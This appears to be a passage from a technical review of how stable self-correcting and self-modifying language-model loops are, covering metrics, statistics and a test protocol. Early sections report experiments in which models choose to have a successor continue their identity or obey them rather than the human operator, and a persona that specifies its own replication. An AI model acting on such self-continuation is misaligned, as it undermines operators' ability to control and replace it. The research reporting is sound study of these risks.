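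A trait can also fade from a model's behaviour faster than from its internal activity. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) passed a trait from a model trained on text about owls through ten generations of models, using numbers as training data. The first generation expressed the trait in 100 of 180 responses and the tenth in 38, while the original untrained model expressed it in none of 300. Over the same generations, the reading from a probe that detects the trait in the model's activations fell by only 11 to 18 percent, depending on the layer.

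This makes it harder to test whether values survive. The values in a prompt can persist while behaviour changes, and here the owl trait mostly disappeared from behaviour but could still be detected inside the model. The trait was harmless and nobody was trying to remove it, so the result doesn't show that the same would happen with a harmful aim.

### Letting a model configure its successor

A model could preserve its aims most directly by building them into its replacement. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested whether models would do this. They trained five open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b and Gemma-4-31B, on statements that "I" refers to the model's weights, the running program, the model family, the model's goal or the model's preferences, depending on the version. The statements expressed no wish to survive.

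In the next scenario, each model had developed a more capable successor and was about to retire. It could train the successor to continue the retiring model's identity, make it take orders from the retiring model, or make it follow the human operator. The table shows the choices, averaged over the five models.

| What "I" refers to | Continues the model's identity | Obeys the retiring model | Follows the operator |
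|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Weights | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| Running program | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| Model family | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |

The models were much more likely to choose continuation when their definition of "I" allowed a successor to count as the same self. The options available also made a large difference. In another scenario, where models had no option to leave the decision to the operator, those without the special training chose a successor that kept their own preferences 98 percent of the time.

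These were all answers to hypothetical questions, and the experiment stopped before any successor existed. We can't extend the figures to a long chain of models. If every generation had a 48 percent chance of choosing continuation and any other choice ended the line, fewer than 3 percent of lines would last five generations. Far more could last that long if training made each successor more attached to its identity than its predecessor was.

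The forum post *persona self replication experiment* describes an attempt to copy a persona for one generation. The researchers trained GPT-4o to take on an "awakened" persona from Reddit, which talks about recursion and becoming. The persona then specified what a copy should preserve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped turn these instructions into 50 training conversations, which the researchers used to train a fresh GPT-4o.

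Without a system prompt, the copy preferred the awakened identity to six alternatives more strongly than its parent did. When both had the persona's prompt, the parent picked out its own answers only 58 percent of the time, close to chance. The post presents this as evidence that the copy is faithful.

The control results weaken that conclusion. When an ordinary GPT-4o received the same prompt but no special training, the parent misidentified that model's answers as its own 78 percent of the time. Since the prompt alone could produce this error, the recognition test provides little evidence about what the training preserved. The copy's preference without a prompt is stronger evidence, although it comes from only four trials per model.

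## Which measures of stability can be trusted

Experimenters have measured the stability of self-correction loops in at least ten ways, and the result can depend on which one they use. GPT-4o's system prompts look unstable if we count changed words, but stable if we compare the answers they produce. The table gives an example of something each measure missed.

| Measure | Detects | Misses | Case |
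|---|---|---|---|
| Net accuracy | Overall gain or loss | Opposite changes that partly cancel | Llama 3.2 lost 82 right answers net, which hid 32 corrections and 114 corruptions (Reitich) |
| c and γ | How often a cycle fixes or spoils an answer | Changes in the rates over time or between starting states | The same Gemini loop had a forecast accuracy of 20 or 58 percent, depending on the starting programs (Wang-Lin and colleagues) |
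| Similarity to the previous state | Whether the text is still changing | Whether the changes matter | Grok-4 kept revising a prompt that barely changed (Stroganov) |
| Distance from the start | Cumulative movement | Whether the movement is good or bad | Claude's research ideas became more original and less feasible (Javaji and colleagues) |
| Recurrence time | Fixed points and cycles | The quality of the repeated states | Some cycles alternated between a working and a broken program (Wang-Lin and colleagues) |
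| Reconstruction score | Content lost over reversible edits | Edits that the model only partly attempted | This happened in 16.7 percent of the edits checked (Laban and colleagues) |
| Critical failures | Sudden large losses | Gradual losses | Smaller drops caused 19 percent of GPT-5.4's losses (Laban and colleagues) |
| The model's own score | Whether the model is satisfied | Real quality | GPT-4 raised its score for a mistranslation from −11 to 0, while a human's stayed at −11 (Xu and colleagues) |
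| Blind comparison with the parent version | Whether one revision changed the answers for the better | Small changes that add up, and differences the judge cannot see | GPT-4o chose by position in all 20 comparisons (Stroganov) |
| Decision to stop | When the model would end the loop | Whether the final state is any good | A small Qwen model judged every answer correct and never revised (Mirzaei) |

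The most trustworthy measures compare the output with a standard the loop cannot influence, such as an answer key, a set of tests or the original document. Changes in wording and the model's ratings of its own output are more useful for explaining a result than for establishing it.

Even a good outside standard measures only the loop as the experimenter set it up. Reitich had a model revise 357 short Python programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the prompt also included material from another model, it broke 100. The model, the programs, the tests and the core instruction were the same, but γ, the share of working programs that revision broke, rose from 8 to 28 percent.

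### Word overlap

Stroganov's word-overlap score is called Jaccard similarity. "Be polite and honest" and "Be polite and brief" contain five distinct words between them and share three, so their overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. The measure ignores word order and repetition, so "Always refuse, never help" and "Never refuse, always help" have an overlap of 1, although they are opposite instructions.

Low overlap between successive prompts doesn't necessarily mean that the model's behaviour has changed. In improvement mode, each GPT-4o prompt had an overlap of around 0.5 with the previous one, and about 30 percent of its distinct words were new, but the blind audit detected no effect on the model's answers. The judge's position bias may have hidden some differences.

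A model can keep revising a prompt even when overlap is high. In two of Grok-4's three improvement runs, Stroganov found overlaps of 0.95 to 1.00 from about the tenth revision onwards, but Grok-4 never judged the prompt finished. One revision, with an overlap of 0.99, added "user well-being" to a list of values, and Grok-4 described the result as "genuinely better".

These small additions can also move a prompt far from where it began. Suppose a prompt only gains words, and each version has an overlap of 0.95 with the one before. After 20 revisions, its overlap with the first version is

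0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

and it contains 2.8 times as many distinct words. Something like this happened to GPT-5.1. In improvement mode, its successive prompts mostly had overlaps between 0.85 and 0.99, while their length grew from roughly 800 words to 2,400. An experimenter therefore needs to compare each version with both the previous one and the first, as Javaji and colleagues did with encoded meanings.

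Measures that aim to capture meaning can also be unreliable. GPT-5.4 was a poor substitute for the specialised scoring programs of Laban and colleagues. For documents of similar length to the original, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the specialised scores, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Edit distance did slightly worse, at about 0.4.

Edit distance also tended to penalise harmless rewording, while model judges and comparisons of encoded meaning tended to score documents too highly when they looked right but contained serious mistakes. A small change in encoded meaning is therefore weak evidence that a ledger or a legal contract is intact.

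### Best-so-far scores

Some studies report the best score a loop has reached so far. This score can never fall, so it hides any later damage.

In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) examined this problem in Terraform code, which describes cloud servers, storage and permissions. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large wrote the code, then repaired it up to five times using reports from a syntax checker and a security scanner. The best-so-far pass rate on the security checks rose from 73 to 83 percent, but the actual pass rate peaked at 83.4 percent after four repairs and fell to 82.6 percent after the fifth.

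That fall is small, but individual checks changed more often. How much more often depends on what counts as a regression. Suppose a check requires encryption and the code defines two encrypted storage buckets. If one loses its encryption, the check then passes for one bucket and fails for the other. Agyekum and Santos's loose rule counts this as a regression, but their strict rule counts only checks that go from passing everywhere to failing everywhere.

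The loose rule found regressions in 24.8 percent of repair steps and the strict rule in 5.2 percent. Agyekum and Santos prefer the strict figure because they consider most of the regressions found by the loose rule artefacts of having several resources in one file. The loose rule does produce false alarms. If one bucket passes and another fails both before and after a repair, the rule counts a regression although nothing has changed. But the strict rule misses real regressions, such as a bucket losing its encryption, so its figure is probably too low.

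The regression rate also depends on the denominator. By the loose rule, 24.8 percent of repair steps had a regression, but only 13.8 percent of runs did. The rate per run is lower because it includes many runs that had no repair step to compare, and so no opportunity to regress. There were 5,968 runs but only 4,440 such steps.

About 37 percent of the loose regressions later disappeared, after an average of 1.2 further repairs. A final score would leave out these temporary failures, while a count of regressions would include them without showing that they were temporary.

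### Convergence, overshoot and oscillation

Wu, Liu and Shu (2026), in *CyberCorrect*, borrowed three measures from control theory, the study of systems such as thermostats that adjust themselves using feedback. Their system gives each answer an error score, s, from 0 to 1. The score rises when five sampled answers disagree, when the model reports low confidence in a step, or when the model finds a gap in the reasoning. They define

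- *convergence rate* as the share of tasks in which s changed by less than 0.05 in the last round
- *overshoot rate* as the share of tasks in which s rose by more than 0.1 in any round
- *oscillation rate* as the share of tasks in which the final answer changed and then immediately changed back.

The CyberCorrect paper tested GPT-4 on 440 reasoning tasks with at most three rounds of correction. Compared with a simple request to reconsider, CyberCorrect raised the convergence rate from 48.3 to 81.2 percent and accuracy from 61.2 to 79.8 percent. It lowered the overshoot rate from 22.7 to 8.2 percent and the oscillation rate from 14.5 to 3.6 percent.

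The accuracy figures are more informative than the first two rates, which depend on the system's own error score. A model that confidently repeats a wrong answer can still converge. CyberCorrect also stops as soon as the score changes by less than 0.05, the same condition that defines convergence, so its high convergence rate partly reflects this stopping rule.

The overshoot rate has a similar problem. CyberCorrect restores the previous answer when the error score rises by more than 0.1. Removing this rollback feature increased the overshoot rate from 8.2 to 15.6 percent. But a rollback happens after the score has risen, so it can't prevent the first rise in a task, and one rise is enough for the task to count as an overshoot. The most likely explanation is that the reported rate leaves out at least some rises that the system reversed.

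Wu, Liu and Shu define the 22.7 percent as the share of tasks whose error score rose at least once, but they also interpret it as meaning that nearly one in four corrections made the output worse. The score tracks errors to some extent, as it has a correlation of 0.71 with human ratings of severity, but a rise in the score does not necessarily mean that a right answer became wrong.

The oscillation rate uses the answers themselves, so it avoids this circularity. However, it only detects two-step cycles, and three rounds allow two chances to find one. On a yes-or-no question, any answer that changes in two successive rounds counts as an oscillation, even if the model is guessing. Recurrence time can detect longer cycles and works over any number of rounds.

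The overshoot rate would be more useful if the score came from an outside test. It would then give the share of runs in which the loop did serious damage at least once, which can't be worked out from γ alone. A γ of 2 percent could mean that a few unstable answers keep breaking or that many answers each break once.

### Time to the first failure

Survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, measures how long it takes for an event to happen. In a self-correction loop, the event could be the first critical failure. The hazard, h(t), is the chance that a run first fails in cycle t, given that it has not failed before. The chance of getting through t cycles without a failure is

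S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

The method can also use runs that end without a failure, which statisticians call censored. A run that stops at cycle 20 without failing might still have failed later if it had continued.

Applying the method to Laban and colleagues' results shows that GPT-5.4's risk of a first critical failure fell as the edits continued. In the first round trip, 13.9 percent of relays had a critical failure. Among relays that had not yet had one, 11.1 percent had their first in the second round trip and 8.4 percent in the fifth. This rate averaged about 4 percent over the last four round trips. Fragile documents and repeated tasks probably explain part of the fall.

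Experimenters should report how many runs remain at each point. In the same data, the share of GPT-OSS-120B's relays that had experienced a critical failure by a given interaction fell from 92.6 percent at interaction 12 to 91.6 percent at interaction 14. This share cannot fall for a fixed set of relays, so the set must have changed.

Survival analysis works for stopping decisions too. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses it to study when agents end a task, with a limit of 20 steps. One of its statistics is restricted mean survival time, the average number of steps before an agent ends the task, counting runs that reach the limit as 20 steps.

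With the same limit, runs in Stroganov's study lasted an average of 2.8 levels for Claude Opus 4.5, 13.7 for GPT-5.1 and 18.0 for GPT-4o. These averages are more informative than the share of runs that stopped, because they distinguish stopping at level 2 from stopping at level 19. A technical limit ended Grok-4's improvement runs at level 18 or 19, so they are censored at those levels.

In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) applied survival analysis to conversations in which a simulated user challenged right answers up to eight times. The pressure came from the user, so these weren't self-correction loops. They tested nine models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. A sudden change in meaning from one user message to the next raised the hazard of a first wrong answer, while a large total change over the conversation was associated with a lower hazard.

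Li and colleagues suggest that models adapt to repeated shifts. But some of their statistical models use a single total for the whole conversation, and a conversation that survives longer has more time to build up a large total. Long survival may therefore cause the large total rather than result from it. Using total drift to predict how long a self-correction loop will last has the same problem.

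### Small changes in the starting text

A loop might behave well from one starting text and badly from another that differs by a single word. Geng and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that the starting text matters. When GPT-4o-mini rephrased the first sentences of book summaries with sampling, longer sentences tended to produce more distinct versions, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation was 0.23 for film scripts, and near zero or slightly negative for some other models. But the sentences compared were entirely different, so the result doesn't show what a small edit would do.

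They also use a mathematical result that doesn't rule out such sensitivity, though it might seem to. If two sets of starting texts go through the same memoryless loop, the probability distributions of their outputs can't become easier to tell apart, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. But this result treats any two different texts as equally distinct, even if they differ by one comma, so a deterministic loop can satisfy it and still turn two nearly identical texts into texts with opposite meanings.

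A direct test would run the loop from a text and from a copy with a harmless change, such as "begin" in place of "start". With sampling, two runs from exactly the same text will also diverge, so the test needs a control:

sensitivity at cycle t = average distance between runs from different starts − average distance between runs from the same start

The experimenter should calculate this for quality as well as for wording. Two runs may end with very different texts that are equally good.

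### Runs, cycles and chance

Ten runs of 100 cycles produce 1,000 cycles of data but only ten independent observations, one per run. If one run breaks a program at cycle 10 and never repairs it, that single mistake leaves the program broken at 91 points in the record.

A standard formula estimates how much information the cycles contain. For n runs of m cycles each, where ρ is the correlation between results within a run,

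effective number of cycles = nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ten runs of 100 cycles and a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,000 cycles are worth about 92 independent ones.

Stroganov avoided this problem by using only one prompt from each run to compare styles. Otherwise, GPT-4o's longest run would have contributed more than 100 nearly identical prompts.

Separate runs can also resemble one another if they start from the same problem. Wang-Lin and colleagues tested 800 programs, but these came from only 20 problems, and programs for the same problem face the same tests. A careful analyst would therefore calculate the margin of error by treating the problems, not the programs, as the independent units.

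Random variation within a run needs to be measured separately. The experimenter can freeze a state, run the next cycle from it 20 times and see how much the results differ. Scoring the same output several times shows how much of that variation comes from the judge.

Variation in the outputs accumulates even without drift. Suppose each cycle moves a document's quality up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 1 point. After 100 cycles, the standard deviation of the total change is √100, or 10 points. One run that ends 10 points lower is therefore weak evidence of drift. If 25 runs end 10 points lower on average, the evidence is strong, because the average has a standard error of only 2 points.

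Rare failures are especially hard to rule out. Suppose an experimenter tests 300 independent cycles and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is h, the chance of this result is (1 − h)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce it at least 5 percent of the time satisfies

(1 − h)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives h ≈ 0.01. At 95 percent confidence, the rate could therefore be as high as about 1 percent per cycle. Over 100 cycles at that rate, the chance of at least one failure is

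1 − (1 − h)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63 percent. A test with no failures at all is compatible with a loop that usually fails within 100 cycles.

Reitich's method for estimating small rates adds half a count to each outcome, which gives 0.5/301, or 0.17 percent, in this example. That is a reasonable single estimate, but someone deciding whether to leave a loop unattended needs the upper limit.

The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same in every cycle, which the document-editing results contradict. Counting complete runs instead of cycles avoids this assumption. Three clean runs of 100 cycles give the same upper limit of 63 percent for a new run, however the risk changes within it. Twenty clean runs lower the limit to 14 percent, and 59 are needed to bring the limit below 5 percent. Seventy-five clean runs of four cycles also add up to 300 cycles, but they provide no direct evidence about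 what happens after the fourth cycle.

### A test protocol

The following procedure combines the outside standards, controls and statistics that a long test needs.

1. **Fix the loop.** Write down the exact model, instruction, temperature, editing method, history and stopping rule before the first run. Define a failure in advance too. If a strict and a loose definition are both reasonable, plan to report both.

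2. **Choose the starting states.** Include sound work and work with known faults, since a loop that never changes anything will preserve the first and fail to repair the second. Add a few pairs that differ by one harmless edit.

3. **Choose the controls.** Run the same model on the same texts with an instruction to rephrase instead of correct. If the task allows it, also spend the same amount of computation on independent attempts. For a loop that adds to its notes or prompt, include irrelevant text of the same length.

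4. **Set the horizon and the number of runs.** Test at least as many cycles as the loop will perform in use. Decide how large a risk would be acceptable and calculate how many clean runs would rule out a larger one. If the model declares that it has finished, record the cycle but continue some runs anyway, to learn whether stopping was a good decision.

5. **Freeze states along the way.** Save every state if possible, and choose several for detailed testing, such as those after 0, 1, 5, 20, 50 and 100 cycles. Repeat the next cycle many times from a few of them to measure random variation.

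6. **Score the frozen states blind on fixed outside tasks.** Use tests or an answer key where they exist. Otherwise, use people or a different model, hide the cycle numbers and shuffle the order. Include some pairs with an obvious difference in quality to check that the judge can see it. Compare the last state with the first as well as with its predecessor, and test behaviour directly if the state is a set of notes or a system prompt.

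7. **Report whole trajectories.** Plot every run, including the worst, and give the number of runs still in progress at each cycle. Report corrections, corruptions and the time to the first failure separately. Give the final score alongside the best one, and calculate margins of error by resampling whole runs, or whole groups of runs that share a starting problem.
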